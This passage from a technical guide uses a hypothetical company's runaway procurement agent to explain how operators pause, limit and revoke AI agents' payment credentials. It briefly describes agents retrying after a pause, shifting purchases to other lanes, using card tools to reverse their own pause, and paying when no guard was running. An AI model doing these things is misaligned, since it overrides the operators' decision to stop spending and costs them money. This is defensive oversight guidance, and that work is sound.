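The choice depends on whether a wrong approval or a delay could do more harm. Fennick can usually wait an hour for connectors, so declining makes sense for the parts card. The second card pays one known provider 300 dollars a day, and a refused top-up could halt the coding agent, so approving is reasonable for that card. A single setting can't treat the two cards differently, though Autopilot's rules might. Approving by default also gives attackers an incentive to overload the server, which is another reason to keep the card's own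 limits low.

A check that takes longer than two seconds fails in the same way as a broken one. An earlier study by the same author measured the APort check at a median of 53 milliseconds, well within that limit. A person can't open a message, compare a charge with an order and reply in two seconds. A second AI agent probably couldn't either, since the fastest model in *APort Vault* took a median of 8.2 seconds to complete an evaluation. If a purchase needs a person's approval, the operator has to get it before giving the agent a working card.

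Other card providers allow even less time. Slash and Weavr's *Authorization forwarding* both give a limit of 1.5 seconds, after which a preset decision applies. Bridge, whose cards draw on stablecoin wallets, doesn't offer this kind of review by default, because submitting the blockchain transaction takes time. An operator using those cards has to run its own check before the agent reaches the checkout.

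When a wallet service holds the signing key, its design blocks payments during an outage, because the agent can't sign without the service. That is safer for the money, but one outage stops payments by every agent that depends on the service.

Operators can't expect agents to refrain from spending when a check isn't running. In one setting of *APort Vault*, the agent had no authority to pay anyone, but its instructions told it to attempt transfers and said that a guard would intercept them. With no guard in place, 5,362 of 22,320 evaluations contained a successful payment. The models were following instructions, so this is little evidence about their judgement, but it shows what could happen if an operator wrote an agent's instructions assuming a check was running when it wasn't.

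### How many lanes are worth having

Each extra lane adds a credential to protect and an account to reconcile. It can also leave money in lanes that don't need it. Suppose Fennick divided the research agent's 200 dollars a day equally among four projects. If one project needs 70 dollars of data one day and the others need 25 each, the total is 145 dollars, well under the daily limit. But the busy project has to stop at 50 dollars, while 75 dollars go unused in the other three lanes.

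Separate wallets tie up cash in this way. Separate cards don't have to, because a card's limit doesn't set money aside and all the cards can draw on one balance. However, runaway spending on one card can then drain the balance they all share.

A rough calculation shows when splitting a budget saves money. Suppose each extra lane takes an hour of someone's time a month, worth 60 dollars. Dividing Fennick's research budget into four adds three lanes, or 180 dollars a month, and reduces the most that one fault can waste in a day from 200 dollars to 50. Fennick would need more than one such fault a month to recover the cost. Replacing the 5,000-dollar parts card with two 2,500-dollar cards costs 60 dollars a month and reduces the worst loss by 2,500 dollars. Fennick would recover that cost if the worst case happened about once every three and a half years.

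Someone usually notices a fault before it reaches the worst case. If the month's 2,600 dollars of spending had been split evenly between two cards, the connector card would have had 1,200 dollars left at 14:00. It would have declined the seventh repeat order and saved Fennick 360 dollars, enough to pay for the extra card for six months. The main benefit of a second card, which this calculation leaves out, is that Fennick could freeze one card and keep buying other parts with the second.

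Cards that expire by themselves make very narrow lanes easier to manage, because nobody has to remember to close them. Single-use cards from Stripe and Ramp go furthest, with a new credential for each purchase, but Ramp's version doesn't yet support subscriptions, recurring bills or metered AI usage, and some bill-payment services reject it. Fennick could buy connectors with single-use cards, but the coding agent's daily top-ups would still need a card that stays open.

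## Pausing one lane

Single-use cards close automatically, but Fennick's parts card stays open until someone stops it. When the finance department ordered a pause at 14:13, the procurement agent was placing a $180 order every two minutes. The steps below deal with the money first, then the agent.

1. Identify the lane. The label on each repeat charge names the procurement agent, and Fennick's list of lanes shows which card that agent uses. If nobody can tell which of two cards is at fault, it is quicker to freeze both and reopen one later.
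2. Block new payments at the enforcement point and at the issuer. Fennick sets its own server to decline charges on the parts card, and sets the card to inactive at Stripe. To stop the research agent, it would end the payment session instead.
3. Hold queued purchases. These include scheduled orders, orders awaiting approval, payments due for another attempt and unused tokens. Fennick should keep them rather than delete them, because some are probably genuine.
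4. Tell the agent that its lane is closed and what to do with unfinished work.
5. Confirm that no new authorization appears. The agent's next order is due at 14:16, so someone should watch the card until at least 14:20.
6. Check the other lanes. The research agent should still be buying about one file a minute, and the coding agent should still be getting replies from its model. Someone should also check the shared Stripe balance, because the repeat orders have reserved 1,440 dollars of it.

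The second step uses two blocks because either can fail. If the server crashes, the frozen card still declines charges, including those from suppliers that have saved its number. The server can refuse the same order if the agent tries to pay with a different card, which the freeze wouldn't block.

The fifth step is easy to get wrong. Stripe declines charges on an inactive card without consulting the operator's server, so the server's log doesn't record the agent's further attempts to buy. Stripe does send a notice of each declined charge, and Stripe's *Update a card* says the reason given is that the card is inactive. A refusal at 14:16 for that reason is good evidence that the pause works, and an approval at that time means it doesn't. A capture at 14:16 may only be a supplier collecting on an earlier order. If the agent has stopped trying to buy, there will be no refusals, and Fennick has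 to rely on the card's status.

### What "pause" means in different products

At most issuers, pausing a single card makes it decline transactions until the operator reopens it. Slash's *Understanding Card Statuses* and Lithic's *Class CardUpdateParams.State* both define a paused card this way. Stripe calls such a card "inactive", and Checkout.com's *Manage cards* calls it "suspended". Pausing a card does not undo a purchase already approved, as the virtual card company Privacy warns in *How do I pause/close Privacy Cards?*.

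Pausing an agent does much less on AgentPay, a service that issues cards to agents. According to its *Policy cookbook*, a paused agent can't get new cards, but the cards it already has keep working. These instructions appear under the heading "Emergency stop". If Fennick's agent had been using an open AgentPay card, pausing the agent at 14:15 would not have stopped the 14:16 order. One of the cookbook's sample policies would limit the damage by capping the total held across all open cards at 100 dollars. An operator can also revoke an agent permanently, but the cookbook doesn't make clear whether this closes the agent's open cards.

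Pausing a whole Lithic account stops it from paying or creating new cards, according to Lithic's *Class Account.State*. Lithic also has business accounts, which group the accounts and cards of one company. Until August 2026, pausing a business account had no effect on its cards. Lithic's *Business Account State Now Enforced in Authorization Decisions* (2026) announced that the pause now declines charges on all of them. An operator who doesn't know about this change could unintentionally stop every agent in the company from paying with its cards.

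A freeze on a consumer card may let more charges through. American Express' *What happens when I freeze my Card?* lists several kinds of charge that a freeze doesn't stop, including subscriptions, payments from a digital wallet and some purchases from merchants that have the card on file. If an agent uses an employee's personal card to reorder from a regular supplier, it might keep buying throughout the freeze. The freeze also ends automatically after seven days.

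Some products have no pause. For example, an operator can only delete an AWS payment session. For each lane, the operator should know in advance which action stops the credential the agent already holds, and whether the agent could still get another.

### How the agent should respond

When a payment fails, an agent will usually look for a workaround. A checkout page may show only that the card was declined, which could mean an empty balance, a technical fault or a deliberate pause.

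If the lane has run out of funds, the agent can reasonably wait for the budget to reset, ask for more money or buy less. If the agent lacks permission, someone has decided that it shouldn't be buying, so it should stop and wait for a person instead. The operator's software receives the reason for the refusal and can pass it on to the agent in plain words: "Finance closed the parts lane at 14:15. Do not retry or pay another way. List your unfinished orders and wait."

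Without such a message, a paused agent might see that it has money available, assume it can still spend, and try again. AgentPay lets agents check a balance before requesting a card. The sample reply gives the amount held, the number of open cards, the limits and the number of pending approvals, but not whether the operator has paused the agent.

The operator can send the message automatically if the issuer reports changes to a card. Lithic's *New card updated event* (2026) describes a notice that gives the card's old and new states. Lithic sends it even when someone makes the change on its website or through customer support, so the agent's software can detect a pause it didn't request.

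Repeated attempts can turn a temporary stop into a permanent one. Bitnob, another card provider, may automatically terminate a card after 11 failed or unsettled authorization attempts, according to its *Card Status Management*. If Fennick's agent kept retrying every two minutes from 14:16, its eleventh failed attempt would come at 14:36. On a card with that rule, Fennick could fix the agent within half an hour and still need a new card.

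The agent also must not move the purchase to another lane. It might ask the coding agent to place the order, or create a new card if it has the tools. Anthropic's *Privacy.com* lists the tools in a connector that lets Claude, Anthropic's AI model, manage Privacy cards. They include tools for pausing and unpausing cards, creating them and raising their limits. An agent with these tools could reverse its own pause. Fennick should therefore withhold them from any agent that spends money, rather than rely on an instruction not to use them.

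### Stopping at once or letting the task finish

Suppose the procurement agent has spent 400 dollars on sensor housings and still needs 60 dollars' worth of seals to fit them. An immediate pause would leave Fennick with housings it can't use. With five more minutes, the agent might buy the seals, but it could also place two or three more connector orders, costing 360 or 540 dollars in total.

Fennick can pause the lane at once and have an employee buy the seals. An unfinished purchase is rarely a good reason to leave a faulty lane open, because a person can usually complete it separately.

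Delay is easier to justify when the agent is partway through work that nobody else can easily finish. If the coding agent is changing software that other employees use, stopping it halfway could leave the software broken. If the only problem is that the agent is spending faster than expected, Fennick could allow it ten more minutes and a few more dollars of model usage. Fennick shouldn't allow this if it suspects theft or doesn't know what the agent is doing.

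Software can also stop an agent between two actions. *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches* (Hemingway, 2026) gives sample code in which an agent checks an external switch before each action, so an action already under way can finish. The sample needs changes before it could protect real money. If the switch's setting is missing, the agent continues, although Hemingway recommends designs that stop in that case. The setting is also an environment variable, which a Python program copies when it starts, so changing it from outside would not stop an agent that was already running. For real use, Hemingway suggests keeping the switch in a shared database such as Redis.

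### What a slow pause costs

Between the first bad payment and the moment the pause takes effect, money keeps leaving at the agent's spending rate. That interval has three parts: the time until someone notices (detection), the time until someone orders the pause (decision) and the time until the issuer starts refusing charges (propagation). The loss is therefore

loss = spending rate × (detection + decision + propagation).

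Fennick's agent spent 180 dollars every two minutes, or 90 dollars a minute. Detection took 10 minutes, decision 3 and propagation 2, so the formula gives 90 × 15 = 1,350 dollars. The agent actually spent 1,440 dollars because it placed only whole orders. For orders of a fixed amount at regular intervals, an exact version of the formula divides the total time by the interval, rounds up and multiplies by the amount. Here, 15 / 2 = 7.5, which rounds up to 8, and 8 × 180 = 1,440 dollars. The two versions always differ by less than the amount of one order.

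The table shows what Fennick would have lost if it had been faster at different points.

| Change | Detection, decision, propagation (minutes) | Loss by the formula | Loss in whole orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 3, 2 | 1,350 dollars | 1,440 dollars |
| Finance can pause without asking | 10, 1, 2 | 1,170 dollars | 1,260 dollars |
| One button freezes the card | 10, 3, 0.5 | 1,215 dollars | 1,260 dollars |
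| Both of these | 10, 1, 0.5 | 1,035 dollars | 1,080 dollars |
| Automatic pause, effective at 14:03 | 2, 0, 1 | 270 dollars | 360 dollars |

Most of the money is spent before anyone notices the fault, so a faster switch helps only a little. At night, the fault could go unnoticed until morning, and the parts card's monthly limit would stop the agent long before any employee did. Pausing the research agent is less urgent, because if it looped at one dollar a minute, the same 15 minutes would cost 15 dollars.

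The delay before a pause takes effect is worth measuring on the real system. According to Lightspark's *Freezing & Closing Cards*, for example, a freeze is instant in the company's test environment because that environment leaves out the exchange with the issuer.

### Who may pause, and what may trigger it

Anyone at Fennick who monitors spending should be able to pause a lane without asking permission. An unnecessary pause is easy to reverse, while each minute spent looking for a manager costs 90 dollars. Fewer people should be able to resume a lane, and the agent should not be able to.

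An automatic pause needs a rule that software can check. Fennick could freeze the parts card after three charges from one supplier within ten minutes. The genuine order at 13:58 and the repeats at 14:00 and 14:02 would trigger the freeze, which would take effect by 14:03. The rule against matching charges would block the first repeat, but it would miss an agent that changed the quantity each time, which the three-charge rule would catch.

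To catch a runaway agent in minutes, the rule also has to read authorizations as they arrive. Stripe suggests having a monitoring agent scan recent transactions for unfamiliar merchants, large amounts or activity at odd hours, and freeze the card if it finds something suspicious. However, Stripe creates a transaction record only after a purchase settles, usually one or two days after authorization, so at 14:10 the transaction list would probably have contained none of the repeat orders.

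The monitor shouldn't hold Fennick's Stripe key, because the key can also reopen cards. Fennick could instead put a small program between the monitor and Stripe that accepts only requests to freeze cards.

Few companies have automatic stops of any kind. PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* (2026) cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 418 IT and security professionals. Only 11% of organizations in the survey automatically blocked an agent that overstepped, although 65% had had an incident involving an agent in the previous year.

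One reason for caution is the cost of false alarms. Suppose each one takes half an hour of an employee's time, worth 30 dollars. An automatic pause would have saved Fennick 1,080 dollars, assuming that Fennick couldn't recover any of the money. At those figures, the rule would break even with 36 false alarms for every real fault, so it pays for itself if more than about 2.7% of alarms are real.

The answer changes if a pause holds up production. If each false alarm costs 500 dollars, nearly one alarm in three would have to be real to justify the rule. Fennick might then raise the threshold to five charges, or have the agent combine its orders so that normal restocking doesn't trigger the rule. Frequent false alarms may also lead employees to reopen the lane without looking, which the calculation leaves out.

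### Reopening the lane

Before Fennick reopens the parts lane, an engineer should find out why the agent repeated its order and fix the cause. Restarting the agent and seeing no further repeats isn't enough, because the same conditions could return. If someone may have copied the card number, Fennick should replace the card instead of reopening it.

Someone also has to sort through the queued orders. If the agent kept trying every two minutes, it would have 30 more orders waiting by 15:15. If Fennick released them all when the card reopened, it would spend another 900 dollars on five orders before the monthly limit stopped the rest. Fennick should release only the orders it still needs, starting with one while an employee watches.

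A lane may be closed for more than one reason. Privacy, for example, automatically pauses cards that nobody has used for over a year (*Why was my Privacy Card paused without my knowledge?*). At Fennick, finance might pause the parts card over duplicate orders while an engineer wants it closed because of a suspicious supplier. The card has only one status, so finance could reopen it without knowing about the engineer's concern. Fennick can avoid this by listing each reason separately and reopening the card only when none remains.

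The issuer's rules can also delay a lane's return to normal spending. Stripe may refuse to reactivate a card if its cardholder has overdue requirements. On Lightspark's cards, refunds and reversals don't restore the day's spending allowance, so a lane reopened the same day may have little of its allowance left.

### Stopping the whole agent

In autumn 2026, two large companies announced products that stop an agent altogether. The cybersecurity company CrowdStrike released its AI Kill Switch on 3 November. EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) reported that the product blocks an agent's access to its AI models through a gateway, the software that carries requests to those models. CrowdStrike also planned to add a way to shut down agents on the computers where they run, but gave no date.

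CrowdStrike describes the switch somewhat differently in two places. CrowdStrike (2026) says in its summary of the autumn release that the switch terminates malicious agents and prevents them from running again anywhere in the organization. On its product page, the company describes cutting off chosen models and providers, and lists control by type of agent as "coming soon". The difference matters to Fennick because its three agents share one provider, so blocking that provider would stop them all.

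Cutting off an agent's access to its model might not stop the spending either, since the card would still work. The agent couldn't plan a new purchase without a model, but ordinary code could still retry a failed payment or place a scheduled order. CrowdStrike's chief business officer, Daniel Bernard, called the choice to kill an agent or leave it running "very binary". Subin's CNBC report, *CrowdStrike launches AI kill switch that it says can stop internal agents* (2026), adds that a person has to decide both to cut an agent off and to restore its access. That is sensible for such a drastic step, but the loss formula must still include the time the person takes to decide.

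Nvidia, the chipmaker, announced its Open Agent Safety Platform on 28 September. *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its two parts. OpenShell is free, open-source software that runs an agent in an isolated environment and checks each outgoing request against a policy. Sentry is an optional monitor on a separate chip, which Nvidia says can quarantine or stop an agent in milliseconds. According to NVIDIA (2026), that chip sits on the only path between the agent and its model in some of the company's systems, so the agent can't get around it.

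Even an instant stop would have saved Fennick only the two minutes of propagation. Seven orders, worth 1,260 dollars, would still have gone through in the other 13 minutes. Sentry also monitors agents automatically, but it acts on agents that exceed their permitted boundaries, and all of Fennick's repeat orders were within the rules.

OpenShell may be more useful for controlling spending because it doesn't have to stop the whole agent. According to NVIDIA, it denies access by default and grants only what a task needs, enforcing these limits from outside the agent's process. Fennick could use it to block the procurement agent's requests to suppliers' checkout pages while the agent continued comparing prices. PYMNTS reports that other companies are also working on partial restrictions, with Microsoft reducing what an agent can do as its risk rises and Cisco screening each request.

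Stopping the whole agent is the right response when the danger goes beyond money, for example when an attacker is using the procurement agent to copy customer files. Fennick would still need to freeze the card separately.

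## Lowering a limit

A lower limit still allows some purchases, whereas a pause blocks every purchase in a lane, including the ones the company needs. Lowering the limit therefore suits an agent whose purchases are mostly right but too large, too frequent or no longer all needed. For example, if a research project is winding down, Fennick can cut the research agent's budget from 200 dollars a day to 50 and leave the agent working.

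Lowering a limit works only if a numerical threshold can separate the purchases the operator wants from the rest. Fennick's repeat orders cost the same as the genuine one, so no cap on the amount could block the repeats without also blocking the next real order for connectors. An operator who suspects theft should pause the lane, because a thief can still spend up to the lower limit.

### Kinds of limit

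| Limit | Example at Fennick | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Per purchase | 500 dollars on the parts card | Any number of smaller purchases |
| Per period | 5,000 dollars a month on the same card | A burst that uses the whole allowance in minutes |
| Per merchant | A scoped token worth 180 dollars at one supplier | Purchases from other suppliers |
| Per session | 8 dollars for an hour of data | A new session, if the agent can open one |
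| Number of purchases | Three orders a day | One very large order |

A limit on the number of purchases would have helped Fennick most. Cross River's *Velocity controls* describes cards that can have both this kind of limit and a spending limit. If the 13:58 order was the first that day, a limit of three purchases a day would have allowed only two repeats, costing 360 dollars. It would also have blocked a fourth genuine order on a busy day.

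Limits for a single merchant are harder to set on a card. Stripe can attach a spending limit to a category of business, so lowering it affects every supplier in that category. The limit doesn't apply to other categories, so an agent that reaches its limit at electronics suppliers could still spend at stationery shops unless another rule prevents it.

Fireblocks offers hourly and daily caps for stablecoin wallets. An 8-dollar hourly cap would limit a runaway loop's spending in much the same way as the 8-dollar hourly sessions. An operator who wants a smaller budget for an AWS payment session can delete the session and open another.

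### Alerts and hard limits

An alert notifies someone when spending reaches a set amount, while a hard limit blocks further spending. The two are easy to confuse in the accounts billed for the coding agent's model usage.

OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes alerts and hard limits. Requests continue after an alert, but once spending reaches a hard limit, they fail until the next month begins or someone raises or removes the limit. An operator can set a hard limit for the whole organization or for one project, which is a subdivision of the account with its own keys.

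OpenAI introduced hard limits on 22 July 2026, according to its *Changelog*. Accounts of how older project budgets worked conflict. In May 2024, Willison (2024) quoted a settings page which said that requests above the budget would be rejected. A user later reported on OpenAI's forum, in *Project limits not being respected*, that support staff had said the budgets only triggered notifications. Anyone who set a project budget before July 2026 should check what it does now.

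Fennick should give the coding agent its own project, so that reaching its limit doesn't cut off the other two agents, which use the same provider.

Anthropic's equivalent of a project is a workspace. *Create and manage Workspaces in the Claude Console* shows the monthly limit and the email notification as separate settings, so an operator who sets only the notification has not capped spending. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, a limit on the default workspace may miss some usage, including sessions of the company's hosted agents. Running the coding agent in a separate workspace is therefore safer.

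Anthropic also caps each organization's monthly spending according to its usage tier. On the Build tier the cap is $1,000. The coding agent alone, spending $300 a day, would reach it on the fourth day. All three agents would then stop until the next month unless Anthropic approved a higher cap.

An agent's software needs to recognize these refusals. OpenAI returns error 429 when spending reaches a hard limit, and Anthropic returns it at the tier cap. Both companies also use 429 for requests that arrive too quickly, and software commonly handles those by waiting and trying again. Software that doesn't read the more detailed error code could keep retrying until the end of the month.

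A monthly limit also does little to enforce a daily budget. At 300 dollars a day, the coding agent needs a limit of 9,300 dollars in a 31-day month, and a loop could use most of that in one day. Fennick's prepaid credit helps, but unused credit accumulates. If the agent uses 200 dollars a day, it has 1,000 dollars left after ten days, and the next morning's top-up brings that to 1,300. Each morning, Fennick should add only enough to bring the balance up to 300 dollars.

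Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits* describes daily spending caps on a gateway, a server that a company runs between the model and its developers' copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. If Fennick's coding agent used the gateway under its own login, a 300-dollar daily cap would trigger warnings at 225 and 285 dollars and then block requests. The warnings appear in Claude Code, so nobody may see them if the agent runs unattended. A cap of zero blocks every request, so it works as a pause. If the gateway can't reach its database, it lets requests through unless the operator has chosen otherwise.

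### How spending is counted

Two limits of 200 dollars can behave differently, depending on which amounts they count and when the count starts again.

If a card limit counted only settled amounts, Fennick's orders that afternoon probably wouldn't have counted toward it until the next day or later. Stripe therefore advises operators who track budgets themselves to add up authorizations as they arrive. But a tip or fee that the merchant adds after authorization can still take spending over the limit.

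The count can also lag behind actual spending. Stripe's running total may be up to 30 seconds behind, which makes no difference for an agent that orders every two minutes. An agent that ordered every five seconds could place about six more orders, worth 1,080 dollars of connectors, before the total caught up. OpenAI warns that spending can slightly exceed a hard limit for a similar reason. Anthropic's gateway adds the cost of a request after the response, so a request sent when spending is just below the cap can push it over.

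A calendar limit starts again at a fixed time, while a rolling limit always counts the most recent hours or days. In the earlier example, the research agent began to loop at 14:00, spent one dollar a minute and reached its 200-dollar calendar limit at 15:56. A rolling limit would have stopped it sooner. The agent normally spends 144 dollars a day, so at 14:00 the previous 24 hours already contained 144 dollars. Each minute the loop adds one dollar and ten cents of the previous day's spending drops out, so the total reaches 200 dollars after

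(200 − 144) / (1.00 − 0.10) ≈ 62 minutes,

at 15:02. After that, the agent can keep spending about ten cents a minute as older purchases drop out. Under the calendar limit it can buy nothing until midnight.

A daily limit may reset at a different time than the operator expects. Stripe's daily limits and those of Anthropic's gateway reset at midnight UTC, which is 7 p.m. in New York in winter. An agent stopped by a daily limit in the afternoon could start spending again just after everyone has gone home. Emburse's *Spending Restrictions* gives the reset time for the company's US cards as midnight Pacific time, eight hours after Stripe's.

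### Two requests at once

Suppose the procurement agent has 300 dollars left in its monthly budget and sends two 180-dollar orders at the same time. Fennick's server handles them in parallel. It checks the first order against the 300 dollars and approves it. Before recording that purchase, it checks the second order against the same 300 dollars and approves that too, so the agent spends 360 dollars.

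A reservation prevents this by checking the budget and setting the money aside in a single step. The first order reserves 180 dollars, which leaves only 120 available, so the second order fails the check. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes a design for wallet software that reserves money this way before it signs a payment. The software handles no other request between the check and the reservation, and it sends requests that fail the check to a person for review.

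The software also needs a rule for releasing money it has set aside. AESP releases a reservation only if signing fails. An agent with a signed payment could still submit it, so the amount counts against the limit even if the agent reports that it cancelled the purchase. Similarly, *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, counts the maximum against its tool and model budgets when it can't tell how much an operation used.

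Wang has not yet published results for AESP, but Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, tested the same kind of race between agents that shared a budget for model usage. The agents overspent in all 30 trials with a simple counter, but never with three safer methods, including a counter that handled requests one at a time. A single agent using the simple counter never overspent. Khan designed the test to trigger the race, so the result doesn't show how often it happens in practice.

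Connectors have a fixed price, but the cost of a model call depends on the length of the reply, so it is harder to reserve the right amount in advance. Khan's default method reserved four to six times the actual cost. If the coding agent has 30 dollars left and each call costs one dollar, reserving five dollars per call allows only six calls at once instead of 30. A more exact estimate removed most of the excess but added about one to two seconds to each call.

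### Reading the results of a budget test

*APEX* (Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues, 2026) tested a spending policy on a simulated version of UPI, India's instant payment system. The policy allowed 10 dollars per request and 100 dollars a day, counting only completed payments. It cut total spending by 27.3%, from 550 to 400 dollars, compared with the same system without a policy. The reported success rate was 52.8%.

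Most of the failures behind that rate were intended. The rate is an average across six scenarios, and in two of them the test script tried to use spent or forged payment tokens, so every request should have failed. Even without the spending policy, the average was 66.7%. The rest of the shortfall comes from two scenarios in which requests exceeded the daily budget. In one, the script sent 20 ten-dollar requests against a 100-dollar budget, so the policy allowed ten and refused ten.

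The saving also depends on how many requests the script sent. Without the policy, those two scenarios cost 200 and 150 dollars, and the policy stopped each at 100. If the script had sent twice as many requests in both, the same policy would have cut total spending by 56%. Neither figure shows how much a real company would save, because the test didn't measure whether the refused purchases were worth making.

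The system ran on a single machine with no real bank, and each scenario had 10 to 40 requests. Uddin and colleagues left races between duplicate requests to future work. That is a serious omission for a policy that counts only completed payments, because two requests that arrive before either payment completes could both pass the budget check.

### The incident with different limits

Fennick's 500-dollar purchase cap never blocked an order. An alert at 80% of the monthly limit, or 4,000 dollars, would not have gone off until 14:14, when the eighth repeat raised spending from 3,860 to 4,040 dollars. An alert for more than 500 dollars in an hour would have gone off at 14:02, even if the agent had bought nothing else.

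Lowering the monthly limit helps only if whoever sets it accounts for what the agent has already spent. If the limit is *L*, the month's spending so far is *S* and each order costs *a*, the agent can place (*L* − *S*) / *a* more orders, rounded down, or none if the result is negative. Just after the 14:10 order, *S* was 3,680 dollars and the agent had placed six repeats. The table shows what would have happened if someone had changed a limit at that moment and nobody had paused the card.

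| Change | Further repeats | Total cost of repeats | What the agent could still buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 2,340 dollars | 60 dollars' worth |
| Monthly limit of 4,000 dollars | 1 | 1,260 dollars | 140 dollars' worth |
| Monthly limit of 3,500 dollars | 0 | 1,080 dollars | Nothing until the next month |
| Purchase limit of 100 dollars | 0 | 1,080 dollars | Small items, up to 1,320 dollars in all |

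The 3,500-dollar limit acts as a pause that lifts automatically when the month ends, whether or not anyone has fixed the agent. The 100-dollar purchase limit is more useful because it blocks the connector purchases but would still let the agent buy the 60-dollar seals from the earlier example. It would fail if the agent started ordering connectors in smaller quantities.

Stripe's sample code can turn an alert into a stop. When spending reaches 80% of a card's 500-dollar monthly limit, the code lowers the limit to 400 dollars. The same rule at Fennick would have cut the limit to 4,000 dollars at 14:14 and blocked the 14:16 order, holding the loss to 1,440 dollars instead of 2,340 without anyone intervening. It would also cut the agent's budget by a fifth in any month when legitimate spending reached 80% of the limit.

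The repeat orders can block genuine purchases even after someone fixes the agent. If Fennick had stopped the agent after six repeats and restored the 5,000-dollar limit, the card would have had 1,320 dollars left for the month instead of 2,400. Fennick could raise the limit to 6,080 dollars to make up the difference, but someone would have to lower it again on the first of the next month. A replacement card wouldn't help, because Stripe counts spending on the old card towards the new one's limits.

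### When lowering a limit changes nothing

An agent may have several overlapping limits or permissions, and products combine them differently. Stripe applies the most restrictive, so a new limit below the others takes effect at once. In AESP, a payment goes through if any of the agent's policies allows it. Suppose the procurement agent has an everyday policy with a 500-dollar purchase limit and an emergency policy with a 2,000-dollar limit. If Fennick lowers the everyday limit to 100 dollars, the 180-dollar orders still pass under the emergency policy.

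Anthropic's gateway gives a personal cap priority over a group cap. Lowering the group's daily cap therefore has no effect on a developer who has a personal daily cap. The group cap applies to each member separately, so a daily cap of $100 on a group of ten lets the group spend up to $1,000 a day.

*ActWithin* (2026) describes signed mandates in AP2, a protocol for payments by agents. The user approves an open mandate, which sets conditions such as a total budget or a maximum number of payments without naming a particular purchase. The signature covers the budget, so nobody can edit it afterwards. To lower the budget, the operator has to issue a new mandate and withdraw the old one.

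The agent may be able to use both the old mandate and the new one until the old one expires or the operator withdraws it. If 2,400 dollars remain on the old mandate and the new one allows 1,000, Fennick has raised the agent's budget to 3,400 dollars while trying to lower it. AP2's guidance describes checks around the agent's signing key to prevent overlapping mandates, so an operator should confirm that its software includes those checks.

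### Raising a limit again

Lowering a limit by mistake delays purchases until a colleague restores it, but raising one by mistake can lose the company money it never recovers. A higher limit also lets a thief or a malfunctioning agent spend more. One person should therefore be able to lower a limit, but raising it should require a second person or stronger proof of identity.

AESP follows this principle. The owner has to confirm any budget increase with a fingerprint or face scan. Adding a recipient or extending a policy's expiry date also requires explicit confirmation, since these changes let the agent spend more. Lowering a budget isn't on Wang's list of critical changes, but the owner still has to sign the new policy.

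Many products don't separate permission to lower a limit from permission to raise or remove it. OpenAI's *Spend Limit* shows that anyone with a suitable administrator key can delete the organization's hard limit with a single command. In Anthropic's gateway, a key that can lower a cap can also raise it, though the gateway records who made each change. Fennick could keep such keys in a small program that lets one person lower a limit but requires a second approval to raise or remove it.

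Anthropic's *Claude Enterprise Admin API reference guide* describes a queue where members ask for higher spending limits. Wang warns that a person who receives 50 requests in half an hour may start approving them without looking. If Fennick's procurement agent requested a higher limit after every refused order, it would send 15 requests in that time. A single request listing all the orders would save the reviewer time and make the duplicates obvious.

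## Rotating and revoking credentials

Suppose Fennick finds the number of its parts card in a log file that outsiders could read. A freeze would protect the money only until someone lifted it, so Fennick has to replace the card.

### Why the order changes after a theft

In a planned rotation nobody but the agent has the old credential, so it can keep working until the new one has passed a test. To rotate the coding agent's API key, Fennick would:

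1. Create a second key with the same permissions and limits.
2. Install it in the agent's software.
3. Make a small test call with it.
4. Look for requests that still use the old key, in case a forgotten script depends on it.
5. Disable the old key and confirm that the provider refuses it.

After a suspected theft, Fennick disables the old credential first and keeps the lane closed until the new one works:

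1. Disable the old credential.
2. Find out how it leaked, and close the leak. An agent that writes its credentials into a log would expose the new one too.
3. Create the new credential, install it and test it.
4. Reopen the lane.

This is because a thief can keep spending while both credentials work. In the earlier example of a copied card number, the thief could spend the remaining 2,400 dollars in five purchases. If Fennick needs half an hour to install and test a replacement, the planned order gives the thief enough time to make all five. If Fennick disables the card first, the procurement agent can't buy parts during that half hour. If the delay costs 30 dollars and a thief would spend the full 2,400 dollars, disabling first is cheaper whenever the chance of theft is above 30/2,400, or 1.25%.

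Some credentials don't allow the old and new versions to work at the same time. Coinbase's wallet service uses a Wallet Secret to prove that a request to sign a payment comes from the wallet's owner. According to Coinbase's *Update wallet secret*, generating a new secret deletes the old one. This also requires two-step verification, so an emergency rotation depends on reaching someone who has the second factor.

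Circle, the company that issues USDC, has a similar credential called the entity secret. Circle's *Entity secret management* warns that rotation takes effect immediately and that requests in progress that use the old secret will fail. Circle suggests rotating the secret regularly, for example every 180 days, and doing so when traffic is low.

With these credentials, even a planned rotation needs a short pause. Fennick would stop new purchases, let current ones finish, replace the secret, test it and allow new purchases again. If that took ten minutes, the research agent would buy ten fewer files.

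Coinbase's *Security best practices* describes rotating an API key as creating a new key and then deleting the old one, so both can work for a time. On Coinbase Prime, its service for institutions, software can request a replacement key, but Coinbase's *API Key Rotation* says that an authorized approver must agree before the new key activates. After a theft, API access stays cut off until an approver agrees.

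### What each revocation reaches

A revocation works only if whoever accepts the credential learns about it or has to ask someone who knows.

| Credential | Who can revoke it | How the refusal takes effect | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card number | Operator or issuer | The issuer declines the next authorization | Charges already approved |
| API key | Account administrator | The provider refuses the next call | Prepaid credit, and any keys a thief created |
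| Access token | Authorization server, usually at the request of the agent's software | The seller refuses it after checking with the server | The token itself, until it expires, at sellers that don't check |
| Refresh token | Authorization server, in the same way | The server issues no new access tokens | Access tokens already issued, unless the server revokes them too |
| Wallet signing key | Nobody, for an ordinary wallet | There is no refusal, so the owner has to move the money | Every copy of the key, and payments already signed |
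| On-chain spending permission | Owner of the account | The contract refuses the next withdrawal | Money already withdrawn, and other permissions |
| AP2 open mandate | No standard procedure | Sellers refuse it after it expires | The mandate itself, until then |

Card numbers are among the easiest credentials to revoke because an ordinary purchase needs the issuer's approval. Replacing one is inconvenient because suppliers that saved the old number need the new one. Fennick should ask its issuer whether suppliers receive the new number automatically, because an unwanted subscription could then continue on the new card.

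An operator can also limit the usefulness of a stolen API key in advance by restricting each key to chosen IP addresses, as Coinbase recommends. A thief who copies the key then can't use it from another network, but an attacker who has taken over the agent's own machine still can.

### Access tokens and refresh tokens

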